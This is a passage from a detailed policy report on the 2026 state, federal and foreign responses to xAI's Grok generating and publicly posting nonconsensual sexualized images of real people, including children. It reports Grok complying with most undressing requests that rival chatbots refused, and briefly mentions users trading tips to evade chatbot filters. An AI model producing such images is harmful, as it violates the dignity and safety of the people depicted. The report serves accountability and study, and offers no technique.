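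Some of the letter's hedging disappeared in the states' announcements. The letter said that the ability to make nonconsensual images "appeared to be a feature, not a bug", and the past tense left open whether xAI's January changes had altered this. Michigan, Pennsylvania and several other states quoted the sentence with "appears". Brian Schwalb, the District of Columbia's attorney general, asserted that X had "encouraged and profited from" the mass production of deepfake pornography. Anthony Brown of Maryland wanted xAI to stop offering the tool immediately. The letter had to be acceptable to the most cautious of its 35 signatories, while each office could be blunter in its own name.

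Kelley Drye's summary and the offices' announcements mention neither a deadline nor a threat to sue. The attorneys general of New York and the District of Columbia wanted xAI to explain its plans "immediately", but they gave no date. The offices would have had good reason to publicize a deadline or a threat, so the letter very probably contained neither. The signatories described themselves as their states' chief law enforcement officers and raised possible violations of criminal law, which a company's lawyers would read as a warning. Each attorney general could still decide what to do if xAI's answer was inadequate or never came.

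## Why the attorneys general singled out Grok

In the letter, the attorneys general accepted that people abuse other AI platforms too and, according to Kelley Drye, that outside "bad actors" helped make the images. They still thought Grok "merits special attention" because, as quoted by CNHI, xAI had "promoted and facilitated the production and public dissemination of such images" and made both as easy as clicking a button. They added that the company had built Grok to produce explicit content and used this as a selling point.

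Each of these charges implies a comparison with other tools. The evidence for the attorneys general's case is strongest on how readily Grok complied and how publicly it posted the results, and weakest on whether xAI promoted nonconsensual images.

### How readily other tools complied

Reuters put similar requests to Grok's competitors in January 2026, as part of its test of Grok. WIRED did the same in June, after finding sexualized material about famous women on Grok's website, and IBTimes UK reported the results.

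| Tool | Reuters, January | WIRED, June |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Complied in 74 of 98 attempts | Public links already contained such material |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Refused every time | Refused |
| Gemini (Google) | Refused every time | Refused one request, produced one image |
| Llama / Meta AI (Meta) | Refused every time | Refused |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Not tested | Refused |

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a long version of the Reuters report, adds that the other chatbots typically refused with a warning about nonconsensual content. Meta said its AI tools would refuse requests for such images. OpenAI said it had safeguards and was closely monitoring how people used its products. Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not reply.

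However, the Reuters reporters made their requests easy to refuse by telling the chatbots that the people in the photographs had not consented. Someone who wanted an abusive picture would have no reason to mention that. It is damning that Grok produced images despite warnings that stopped its rivals, but the test does not show how often the rivals would have refused the same edit if the user had said nothing about consent.

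Google's and OpenAI's chatbots had not always refused such requests. In the U.S. Senate's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026), eight senators cited a recent WIRED report that these chatbots could turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. In a Reddit community devoted to evading AI safeguards, one user asked for a picture of a woman in a sari to be altered this way, and another promptly posted the result. Reddit later removed the community. OpenAI and Google may have tightened their filters before Reuters ran its test in mid-January, or the results may differ because people worded their requests differently.

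The filters on Grok's rivals were therefore fallible, but the people who misused those tools were swapping tips on how to get past them, while users on X simply asked Grok. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told WIRED in June that xAI had still not brought Grok "up to the standard of the other mainstream tools". The June test is weaker evidence on undressing because it also involved other kinds of degrading scenes, such as the one picture Gemini produced, which showed a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

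Grok looks less exceptional beside dedicated nudify tools. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier research on commercial websites that need only an uploaded photograph and a click, some charging as little as six cents a picture. These tools existed before Grok, but xAI offered something close to them for free, to people who were already looking at the photograph.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, take more effort to use than Grok. Cui and colleagues studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request explicit fakes. Many requesters could not make the pictures themselves, so they posted a photograph and waited for one of a small group of skilled users to do it. One of those users made 780 of the items in the study.

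### Publishing on a large social network

Grok posted its pictures on X underneath the victim's own photograph, which ChatGPT and the nudify websites do not do. Experts on online harassment told Conger and colleagues that what happened on X was "unique for its public nature and sheer scale". For comparison, the reporters cited Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes until it closed in 2025. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people.

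Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 explicit AI-made images and videos posted on 4chan over 41 days, from 27 January to 8 March 2026. Even at the lowest of the three main estimates for early January, Oh's 6,700 an hour, Grok posted that many sexualized images on X in less than four hours. The 4chan material was much more explicit, so this comparison measures volume, not the harm done by each picture. Still, it is hard to find another service that published altered pictures of people at close to Grok's rate.

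Grok stood out because it combined a weak filter with access to other people's photographs and automatic publication, not just because it was an image generator inside a social network. Meta offers its assistant within Facebook and Instagram, and that assistant refused WIRED's requests. OpenAI's video app, Sora, also let people share what they made. According to the Digital Watch Observatory's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, OpenAI said in March 2026 that users could upload pictures of people only after attesting that those people had consented. That rule is a modest protection because users can lie, but the @Grok account would edit a stranger's photograph without asking about consent at all.

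Such pictures could also be hard to get removed from X. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 audit in which researchers reported nonconsensual sexual images to X. X removed none of the images reported as nonconsensual within three weeks, but it quickly removed those reported for copyright infringement. The audit predates Grok's image editor, so it isn't evidence of how xAI designed Grok. But it supports the attorneys general's complaint that X ignored requests for removal, and it suggests that X could act quickly when it chose to.

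Outsiders also found X harder to examine than some other companies. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X refused the group's application for data and did not answer its complaint. Apple's and Google's app stores made access relatively straightforward, and AlgorithmWatch's tests of those stores have so far found that obvious tools for sexualizing people were hard to find. Meta allowed access, but under rules the group considered burdensome.

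The charge that Grok spread sexual images publicly fits early January better than 23 January, the date of the letter. By then @Grok was posting far fewer of these images, while the app and website still made them in private, so Grok was becoming more like an ordinary nudify tool. The attorneys general's claims about what xAI had allowed to happen were well supported, but public posting had become a weaker reason to treat Grok differently in future.

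### What xAI sold, and what it promoted

xAI had plainly marketed explicit content, most visibly through spicy mode. Its main competitors had stricter written rules, although a ban on nonconsensual images was common to all of them.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids users to generate nonconsensual intimate imagery, and also forbids content made for pornography or sexual gratification, with possible exceptions for purposes such as art and education. An August 2025 copy of OpenAI's image rules barred editing a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "non-consensual intimate content" but prohibit using a person's likeness without consent only where this could "confuse authenticity".

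xAI's own policy in 2025 had banned pornographic likenesses of real people. The difference was that xAI wanted to sell sexual pictures of imaginary adults, so its filters had to work out who was real. Under Google's rules, a pornographic picture is usually forbidden whoever it shows. xAI had taken on a harder filtering problem for commercial reasons, and it was fair of the attorneys general to hold the company responsible for solving it.

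In a May 2026 disclosure to potential investors, quoted by IBTimes UK, SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, warned that Grok's explicit modes "present heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". Companies list many possible risks in these documents, so the warning is not an admission that xAI intended the images. But it does make it difficult for the company to argue that explicit modes are unrelated to nonconsensual images.

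The attorneys general also wrote that the ability to make *nonconsensual* images "appeared to be a feature, not a bug", but the marketing does not establish that. When spicy mode launched, it did not work on photographs that users uploaded, and offering adults a way to make sexual pictures of invented people is lawful in most circumstances. "A feature, not a bug" better describes dedicated nudify websites, many of which openly offer to undress women.

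The word "promoted" has a similar weakness. According to the detection company Copyleaks, as published in the Arizona Daily Star, adult-content creators on X helped start the trend by asking Grok for sexualized images of themselves to use as marketing. Other users then began requesting pictures of celebrities and strangers. If that is right, the trend grew out of consensual use that xAI had not organized. Musk's bikini picture of himself and his laughing emojis at edits of famous people come closest to promotion. They made light of the practice and probably helped it spread, but Musk was not inviting users to undress private individuals with either one.

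"Facilitated" is much easier to defend because it rests on facts a court could accept without deciding what anyone at the company wanted. xAI built the editor, connected it to every photograph on X and left it running for more than ten days after the date it says it learned of the abuse.

### The senators' letter and earlier letters from the states

The eight senators addressed more companies than the attorneys general did. On 13 January they wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Meta, X, TikTok, Snap and Reddit, and treated X as one example of an industry problem. Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware led the group, all Democrats. They did not write to OpenAI, even though the WIRED report they cited was partly about its chatbot. Most of the companies they wrote to run networks where people share such pictures, whether or not they also make the tools that generate them.

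The senators focused on sexualized images that don't show nudity. They asked whether each company's definition of non-consensual intimate imagery covered "sexually suggestive but non-nude content" and what it did about "virtual undressing". They also asked how the companies blocked such edits, prevented people from profiting from the results and notified victims. The senators set a deadline of 29 January and asked the companies to preserve internal emails, chat logs and risk assessments.

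The senators' approach was better for comparing companies, because six sets of answers to the same questions could have shown whether X was unusual. It was a weaker way to stop what Grok was doing that week, because the senators asked for information and could not compel anyone to provide it without a committee subpoena. The Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's *Senator Blunt Rochester Leads Colleagues in Letter to Tech Companies* (2026) describes them as "demanding the removal" of the images, but none of the letter's nine requests was for removal.

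Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján had already urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk dealt with the problem, as Fortune (2026) reported on 9 January. Luján also signed the letter of 13 January. Removal would have hurt xAI quickly, but it would also have deprived millions of people of a social network they used for other things.

Attorneys general had usually addressed the AI industry as a whole. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to xAI and other companies about chatbots' sexual conversations with children, warning, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." The top signatures were those of Kwame Raoul, Jeff Jackson and two Republicans, Alan Wilson of South Carolina and Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee. Wilson and Skrmetti did not sign the January letter. The earlier letter may have attracted more signatures because it singled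 out no company, or because it was only about children.

Caribbean Life describes another letter, in which 42 attorneys general asked large technology companies for safeguards to protect children and vulnerable people from chatbots. A joint letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, which may be the same one, criticized chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. It also objected to the sexual exploitation of children in conversations with chatbots.

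Those letters dealt mainly with what chatbots wrote. On intimate images, the states had previously focused on the businesses around nudify tools. Also in August 2025, 47 attorneys general asked search engines to make such tools harder to find and payment companies to stop processing payments for them. The January letter mentions several years of work by states and industry against nudify tools. The attorneys general applied that campaign to a mainstream AI company by writing to xAI alone about pictures its own product had made.

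### Blaming the users

Musk and the companies put most of the blame on the people who requested the pictures. This is partly fair, because users chose the victims and typed the requests, and a small number of repeat users made a large share of the pictures that Fontana and colleagues later studied. The attorneys general agreed that people who requested such pictures should be punished, and demanded that xAI suspend and report them.

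In the Reuters test, the same people made much the same requests of four systems and only Grok complied, so users' intentions cannot explain the difference. The Pennsylvania Attorney General pointed out that some of Grok's pictures of children violated the app's terms of service. A company can fairly blame users who break its rules, but here xAI's own software was producing the forbidden pictures and, on X, publishing them.

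### Whether pursuing one company helps

The more serious objection is that nudify apps and open-weight models would still exist if Grok stopped making these images. Cui and colleagues conclude that moderating a single platform is not enough, and their data support this. A detection service attributed 42.4 percent of the wholly synthetic images on the 4chan board to the Stable Diffusion family of open-weight models, and 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan, another open-weight model. Users also linked to web services, including Grok and Meta AI. The detection service could not reliably trace altered photographs, the kind of image Grok was best known for, so Grok's share of those is unknown.

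Removing such models from one site does not get rid of them either. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned content depicting real people. A 404 Media report cited by *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) called the ban a major blow to nonconsensual AI pornography. Yet Cui and colleagues found an archive of explicit models, nearly all first published on Civitai or a similar site, Hugging Face. The original host had deleted 63 percent of them at least once, but people could still download them.

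Large companies also help people find these tools. Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 332 advertisements containing CSAM that Meta had failed to detect that year, many of them for nudify apps. Meta's chatbot may refuse to undress anyone while its ads direct people to apps that will, which a comparison of chatbots alone misses.

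The objection shows that action against xAI could not be sufficient, but not that it would be pointless. Most of the users Fontana and colleagues identified had obtained only one confirmed image. People who make a casual request in a thread seem much less likely than 4chan's regulars to install a model or wait for a stranger's help, so many pictures would probably never exist if Grok refused to make them. No one has measured how many people switched to another tool.

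The attorneys general also argued that xAI's conduct would influence other companies. They urged it to be "a leader in this space", and Sunday called it an "industry pioneer and leader" that should set an example. Calling xAI a leader was generous, because its main competitors were already refusing requests that Grok accepted. The risk was that these competitors would relax their own filters if xAI could attract users with looser ones without penalty. Making xAI meet the existing standard would remove that incentive for companies with a business to protect, but it would have little effect on an anonymous person running a downloaded model at home.

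## State investigations, federal law and the company's answer from January 2026

By the time the 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI on 23 January, California and Arizona had opened formal investigations. California had also accused the company of breaking specific laws and given it a deadline. Federal officials had fewer options. The FTC could not enforce the Take It Down Act's removal rule until May, and members of Congress could only propose new laws or ask companies to act.

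### California's investigation and cease-and-desist letter

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation on 14 January, just after Governor Gavin Newsom called for one. The same day, X promised to block revealing edits of real people. When asked for comment, xAI sent its automated "Legacy Media Lies" email, according to Engadget's *California is investigating Grok over AI-generated CSAM and nonconsensual deepfakes* (2026).

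Two days later Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. According to *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), the company had to stop creating or publishing "digitized sexually explicit material" showing minors or people who had not consented, and stop helping anyone else to do so. The same applied to any image of a person who was, or appeared to be, under 18 in real or simulated sexual conduct. Bonta expected xAI to confirm within five days, by 21 January, what steps it was taking.

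Bonta cited four sets of laws. Section 1708.86 of the Civil Code, which an amendment, AB 621, had strengthened on 1 January, covers sexually explicit deepfakes. Penal Code sections 311 onward cover CSAM, and section 647(j)(4) covers distributing intimate images without consent. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the state's unfair competition law, forbids any unlawful business practice. Under it, the state can seek a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each breach of one of the other laws, without a criminal conviction.

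The ban on helping others bears on xAI's defense that users are to blame, because a company can aid an unlawful act even if someone else chose the victim and typed the request. Sam Dordulian, who once worked in the Los Angeles district attorney's sex crimes unit and now represents deepfake victims, told CalMatters (2026) that X and xAI appeared to be violating AB 621.

But Dordulian also described a gap in the law. Clients struggle to prove a violation because the existing statutes apply only if someone distributed the picture. One client, a nanny, alleges that the father of the children she cares for made sexual images of her from her Instagram photographs. She found the sexual images on his iPad. Since she can't use the deepfake laws against him, her case rests on negligence and emotional distress.

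Bonta said in his announcement that "the creation of this material is illegal", which is true of CSAM. For images of adults, Dordulian's experience suggests that California had a stronger case over @Grok, which published its pictures, than over the app and website, where users could keep them private.

California's demands were also narrower than those the 35 attorneys general made a week later. Bonta wanted an end to sexually explicit material, while the 35 also wanted xAI to block bikini pictures and suggestive poses. An attorney general who accuses a company of breaking named laws can demand only what those laws require, but can ask for anything in a letter of concern.

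Bonta had opened the investigation only two days earlier, so the state cannot have had much evidence of its own for the accusations. The announcement relies on news reports and on AI Forensics' sample of 20,000 images. In it, Bonta calls the material "potentially illegal" but also says that xAI's conduct violates state law.

Former employees were an obvious source of better evidence, and some had told Business Insider that they saw Grok generate illegal sexual material. But California's new protections for AI whistleblowers cover only catastrophic risks, those that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Jennifer Gibson of Psst, a group that arranges free legal help for tech workers, told CalMatters that people who report deepfakes to the authorities need protection too.

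If xAI replied to California by the deadline, neither side published the reply. The company had responded in some form by 17 February, since Bonta complained that day that it had deflected responsibility. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that, nearly four weeks after the deadline, Bonta said discussions with xAI were continuing and was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped. He also objected that xAI still let paying subscribers make some sexualized content, and said that stopping now did not mean "you get a pass on what you did".

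California does not appear to have sued xAI since then. In November it sued a different AI company, OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The xAI investigation could still end in a suit or a settlement, since cases of this kind often take more than a year.

### Arizona, Florida and the count of 37

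Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes opened an investigation on 15 January. Her office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X’s AI Chatbot* says the office will determine whether anyone violated Arizona law, but cites no statute and sets no deadline. The announcement asks people who believe Grok's images harmed them to file a complaint.

Complaints would help Arizona more than another count of images would. Researchers can show that Grok posted a picture, but usually only the person in it can say that she did not consent. A resident's complaint also connects the picture to Arizona, which the state would need to do in court. Mayes signed the joint letter eight days later. Arizona does not seem to have announced any findings or a lawsuit.

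New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, and a state representative said they would propose an Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act, according to State AG Report's *AGs Step Up AI Accountability*. Minnesota later banned nudify technology, and xAI sued to block the ban, Masnick reported in July on the technology blog Techdirt.

WIRED counted at least 37 attorneys general taking action against xAI. Social Media Today repeated the number beside its account of the joint letter, which made it look like a count of signatures. WIRED seems to have reached 37 by adding California and Florida, which were dealing with the company separately, to the letter's 35 signatories. Arizona was already one of the 35, so it would not have raised the total.

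WIRED reported that Florida's attorney general's office had been in contact with the company, but Florida appears to have published no demand and opened no formal investigation. "Taking action" therefore covered anything from talking to the company to accusing it of breaking the law, and most of the 37 attorneys general had only signed a letter.

### What xAI answered, and what became of the demands

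No answer from xAI to the 35 attorneys general, public or private, has come to light, but that does not prove the company ignored them. Some of the signatories had met xAI before they wrote, and they framed their requests as part of a continuing discussion. Attorneys general usually keep such talks confidential. The public knows that xAI was talking to California in February only because Bonta mentioned it in an interview.

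Still, xAI had reason to publish a detailed plan if it had one, because the attorneys general had publicly questioned whether its safeguards would last. X did issue a long statement in November, after two of the signatories, Oregon and Virginia, had sued. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) describes the statement as a marked change from Musk's laughter in January.

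State AG Report divides the letter into five requests for information, treating the request that safeguards reduce harmful output across the whole platform as a separate request. Without a reply, the only evidence of how the companies responded to the requests is their later conduct.

xAI did not meet the main demand, that Grok no longer be capable of making NCII or CSAM. Reuters' reporters still obtained sexualized pictures days after the letter, and Fontana and colleagues found more on X in February and March. The attorneys general had also warned xAI not to put the problem behind a paywall, yet in March the company extended its paywall, although it improved its filters as well.

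The companies partly complied with the attorneys general's requests to remove material, but often only after outsiders had found it, as NBC News did in April and WIRED did in June. Neither company has published a worldwide total of removals, so outsiders cannot tell what fraction of January's pictures is gone.

There is more evidence of action against users. Masnick (2026) reports that police have arrested a number of people for using Grok to produce CSAM, in some cases after X reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Masnick links to one example, an announcement by the attorney general of South Carolina, a state that did not sign the letter. By July xAI had also sued a user.

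These cases are weak evidence that the letter changed anything. Federal law already required X to report apparent CSAM, and Musk had promised consequences for users three weeks before the attorneys general wrote. This was the easiest of their demands for xAI to meet, because it matched the company's view of who was responsible. It is unclear how many people X suspended for making nonconsensual pictures of adults, which the letter also covered.

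Of the attorneys general's demands, the one for a setting that would let people keep Grok away from their posts has the least evidence of being met. Under the safeguards X described to NBC News in April, the company decides whether Grok can use a photograph, rather than the person who posted it.

### The app stores and the DEFIANCE Act

Senators Wyden, Markey and Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, which the companies could do without court action or a new law. The senators argued that the apps broke the stores' own rules on illegal content and the sexual exploitation of children. Advocacy groups made a similar request on 15 January.

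Apple and Google could have removed X and Grok from their app stores within hours. They are private companies, so the First Amendment would not have prevented this, and they would not have had to prove that xAI broke the law. There is no report that either company removed either app. CalMatters noted in mid-January that downloads of the Grok app were rising in both stores, so removing it would have meant losing a popular product.

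Removing the apps would also have left much of the problem in place, because it would have stopped only new downloads. People could still have used X and Grok in a web browser, and apps already on their phones would normally have kept working. The threat of removal was probably more useful than removal, because Apple and Google could have required better filters before allowing the apps back.

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act without opposition on 13 January. The bill would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue for at least $150,000 when someone knowingly shares the images or makes them in order to share them. The 2022 federal law on intimate images lets victims sue for a similar sum but may not cover altered pictures. An earlier version of the DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate in 2024 but not the House, which had not voted on the new one when the attorneys general wrote.

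A right to sue would let victims act without waiting for the FTC or a state. It would work better against users than against xAI, because a plaintiff would have to show what the defendant knew about a particular picture, and xAI could also raise Section 230 as a defense. But many of those users are anonymous and could not pay $150,000. The bill also concerns intimate images, so it would do little for a woman whom Grok had shown in an opaque bikini.

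### The removal rule takes effect

The Take It Down Act's removal rule took effect on 19 May. About a week earlier, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to more than a dozen companies to remind them of the act's requirements and penalties. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026) lists X as a recipient, along with Meta, Reddit, Snapchat and TikTok. Ferguson told the companies that they must clearly explain how to request a removal.

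The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. The text of the Act leaves open whether the removal rule covers AI-generated images. The letters indicate that the FTC evidently thinks it does, since nudify tools produce little besides such images. *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, takes the same view.

The letters also suggest that the FTC might consider Grok's own website covered by the rule. The website is not an obvious fit, because people mostly use it to make pictures rather than share them. But the same is true of many nudify tools, and the FTC advised their operators of an "obligation to comply". The case for covering Grok's website is stronger because WIRED found public links there to sexualized pictures that users had made. However, a warning letter gives only the agency's opinion, and a court could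 read the definition more strictly.

A company that refuses to comply faces civil penalties of up to $53,088 per offense, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. If X ignored 1,000 valid requests and each counted as one offense, the maximum would be about $53 million. The penalty depends on how many requests a platform mishandles, not on how many images its software makes, so a company that promptly removes every reported image owes nothing under this rule, however many it generates.

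The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against X under the Act. Before the deadline, CyberScoop's *Here’s how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* quoted experts who questioned whether the agency had the resources to enforce it and how high a priority enforcement would be. Those doubts are reasonable, but the absence of a case does not confirm them, because X may be honoring most requests or the FTC may be investigating in private. Sexualized pictures that stay online do not by themselves prove a violation, since the 48 hours begin only when somebody sends a valid request.

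### What the removal rule adds to the letter

The attorneys general had asked xAI to eliminate the images already made and, in the meantime, to honor removal requests as if the federal rule were in force. Since 19 May, the rule has required X to honor those requests. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself on X can start a legal deadline by requesting its removal, without hiring a lawyer or persuading an official to take up her case. She doesn't have to show who made the picture or report each identical copy.

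The rest of the demand is still voluntary for xAI. The attorneys general wanted the company to find the images itself, which it could do for everything @Grok had posted. Under the federal rule, victims have to find the images and identify them to the platform, perhaps while strangers are still sharing them. Many victims will never find them, especially if they are in a thread the victim has not seen or on a website the victim does not use.

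The duty to remove identical copies helps less with AI images than with leaked photographs. When an ex-partner posts a real picture, the same file tends to circulate, and software can match the copies. If ten users each ask Grok to undress the same woman, they produce ten different pictures. Removing one does not help the platform find the other nine, so she would have to report each of them.

Many of the pictures from January also fall outside the rule because they do not meet the federal definition of an intimate image. X can lawfully refuse to remove most bikini and underwear pictures, unless a state law or its own policy requires their removal.

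The rule also does not govern what Grok can generate. Congress wrote it for platforms that host pictures, and it requires no filter, no test of a model before release and no limit on editing other people's photographs. X could comply fully while Grok kept making new images. If X removed a picture of a woman and a user then had Grok make another, she would have to find the new one and request its removal, and X would have another 48 hours to act.

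## What governments outside the United States did, and how it compares with the letter

Governments abroad had some powers that no American official had in January 2026. Indonesia's communications ministry could have Grok blocked without asking a judge, and the European Commission could fine X a percentage of its worldwide revenue. Many of these governments also acted before the 35 attorneys general, who wrote 23 days after the surge began on 31 December. But by early December 2026, every block had long since ended, and no government outside the United States appears to have fined X or xAI over the images.

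### Three countries block Grok

On 10 January Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Indonesia's minister of communication and digital affairs, Meutya Hafid, said the government regarded nonconsensual sexual deepfakes as "a serious violation of human rights". Malaysia's communications regulator suspended access the next day. The Philippines announced a block on 15 January and imposed it on the 16th.

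The Philippine government gave the most specific legal grounds. Its Department of Information and Communications Technology held that Grok violated the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009 and the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012. Indonesia's ministry can block services under a 2020 regulation that requires them to keep prohibited content off their systems, and Malaysia's communications law forbids obscene material online. Indonesia and Malaysia both outlaw pornography in general, so their officials could avoid some of the questions that divided American lawyers, such as whether the woman in a picture had consented.

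The governments lifted their blocks after the companies made promises. The Philippines restored access on 21 January, after five days, when xAI committed to removing specific tools that had raised child safety concerns. Malaysia followed on 23 January, the day of the attorneys general's letter, after X announced additional safeguards. Indonesia kept its block longest, for 22 days, and lifted it on 1 February after X wrote to the ministry about the steps it was taking.

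These governments probably won little that xAI had not already conceded. X had announced its worldwide block on revealing edits on 14 January, before any of the three restored access, so Malaysia may have accepted a measure that already applied everywhere. The promises were also unproven. When Reuters reporters tested Grok on 27 and 28 January, after two of the three blocks had ended, it still complied with two thirds of their requests for sexualized pictures. The reporters were working from the United States and Britain, so Grok may have refused more requests in the Philippines or Malaysia, but no published test shows that it did.

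A block on Grok was also incomplete. Internet providers can cut off Grok's website and app, but @Grok's replies are ordinary posts on X. Because X is encrypted, a provider cannot block just one account's posts, so the altered pictures could still reach people unless X cooperated or the government blocked all of X. During the block, people who used Grok for harmless purposes lost access to it, and the pictures already on X stayed up.

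### Requests and warnings

Japan's approach was the closest to the attorneys general's letter. On 9 January its Cabinet Office summoned representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary, asked for improvements and handed over written questions. Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible, disclosed the meeting a week later and said X had not yet replied. The government had suggested it might issue "administrative guidance" under Japan's AI Promotion Act if nothing improved. That would also have been only a request, because such guidance is not binding and the act contains no penalties.

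India had more leverage. Priyanka Chaturvedi, a member of parliament, complained to the IT ministry and demanded a review of Grok's safety mechanisms. On 2 January the ministry ordered X to fix the problem and report within 72 hours on what it had done, and warned that X could lose its legal immunity for users' posts. Under Indian law, a platform has that immunity only if it takes care to follow certain rules. Section 230 has no such general condition, so an American attorney general could not have made the same threat.

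A case in Ireland shows that a company risks little by turning down an invitation. An Irish parliamentary committee on media asked X to attend a meeting on 4 February about regulating online platforms, and X refused. Meta, Google and TikTok agreed to attend. Alan Kelly, a Labour member of parliament, called X's refusal "disgraceful", but the committee's letter did not require X to attend.

### Ofcom's investigation of X

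Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act 2023. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), named after the company that provides X in Britain, covers sections 9 to 12 and 20 to 22 of the act. These sections require a platform to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering it, remove it swiftly once aware of it, and give users a way to complain. Platforms have separate duties to protect children from pornography.

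Because these duties concern how a platform is run, Ofcom can ask whether X had properly assessed what would happen when it let a chatbot alter strangers' photographs in public. It does not have to prove that X or xAI created any particular picture, or that an executive knew about it. For a case about millions of images, Ofcom's question is much more practical than the one an American prosecutor would face under the Take It Down Act.

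The act has a large gap, however. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with one another, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the act covers a chatbot, it generally does not cover pictures that the chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless users can share them with one another on the service or they are pornographic. Pornographic pictures need age checks. Ofcom therefore concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, but it was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks. The attorneys general's demands, in contrast, covered Grok's app and website, where the most explicit pictures came from.

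Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information in the week after it opened the case, and it can fine a company that answers late or inaccurately. In February it announced a "behavioral audit", in which its researchers would use accounts and devices it controlled to examine X and the version of Grok on it. Digital Policy Alert dates the audit to February and March. Ofcom does not appear to have published the results.

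On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to concentrate on illegal content, which includes NCII and CSAM. It had found that, in certain circumstances, people whose age X had not verified could still reach pornography meant to be restricted to adults. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom then set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content without deciding whether X had broken them. The fix was the only concrete correction in nine months of investigation, and Ofcom acknowledged that the flaw had nothing directly to do with the reports about Grok that had started the case.

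The case was still open at that point, and Ofcom said it would publish another update before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before reaching a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X after reports AI chatbot Grok used to create sexualised* reported that on 12 January Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, called for a swift result because the public and the victims would "not accept any delay". Ofcom had warned that such cases typically take months, but this one has taken most of a year without a provisional finding.

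In May 2026, X reached a settlement with Ofcom in which it promised to deal with reports of terrorist and hateful material. Figueiredo (2026) confirms in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* that the settlement had no bearing on the Grok case.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigations of X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether they processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in adequate safeguards against harmful altered images. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whether it is edited in a public thread or a private app, so the office can examine the standalone service, which Ofcom could not. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover. It does not appear to have announced a decision.

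### Would a British ban have been censorship?

On 9 January Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, called the images unlawful and said of the government's response, "I've asked for all options to be on the table." Many people took this to include a ban on X. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, called for sanctions against Britain if it banned X. The next day Musk called the British government "fascist" and said it wanted "any excuse for censorship".

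The complaint has some merit as an objection to banning the whole network. Millions of British people use X for politics, news and conversation, and a block would have cut all of them off because of what some users did with one feature. Ofcom said in its February update that the law sets a high bar for blocking a site, and that it was unlikely to seek blocking orders routinely because they could affect freedom of expression.

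The complaint is much weaker against what Britain did. Ofcom asked X for an explanation, waited a week and opened an investigation into whether the company had followed existing law. Sharing intimate images without consent and possessing sexual images of children were already crimes in Britain. Musk himself had promised on 3 January that people who made illegal pictures would face consequences. Requiring Grok to refuse to undress strangers would remove very little that anyone has a right to publish, and X would remain available for everything else.

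Ofcom could not have imposed a ban quickly. It has to ask a court, which can order internet providers to block a site, or payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from it, only where that is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in an October letter that Ofcom can begin the process only while a service is still breaking its duties, and that an interim order takes nearly as much evidence as a full one (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). X's lawyers could have replied that its changes on 9 and 14 January had ended any breach. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order a company to take interim action in urgent cases, with suitable safeguards. With that power, Ofcom might have been able to make X switch off @Grok's photo editing in the first week of January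 without affecting the rest of the network.

### The European Commission's case

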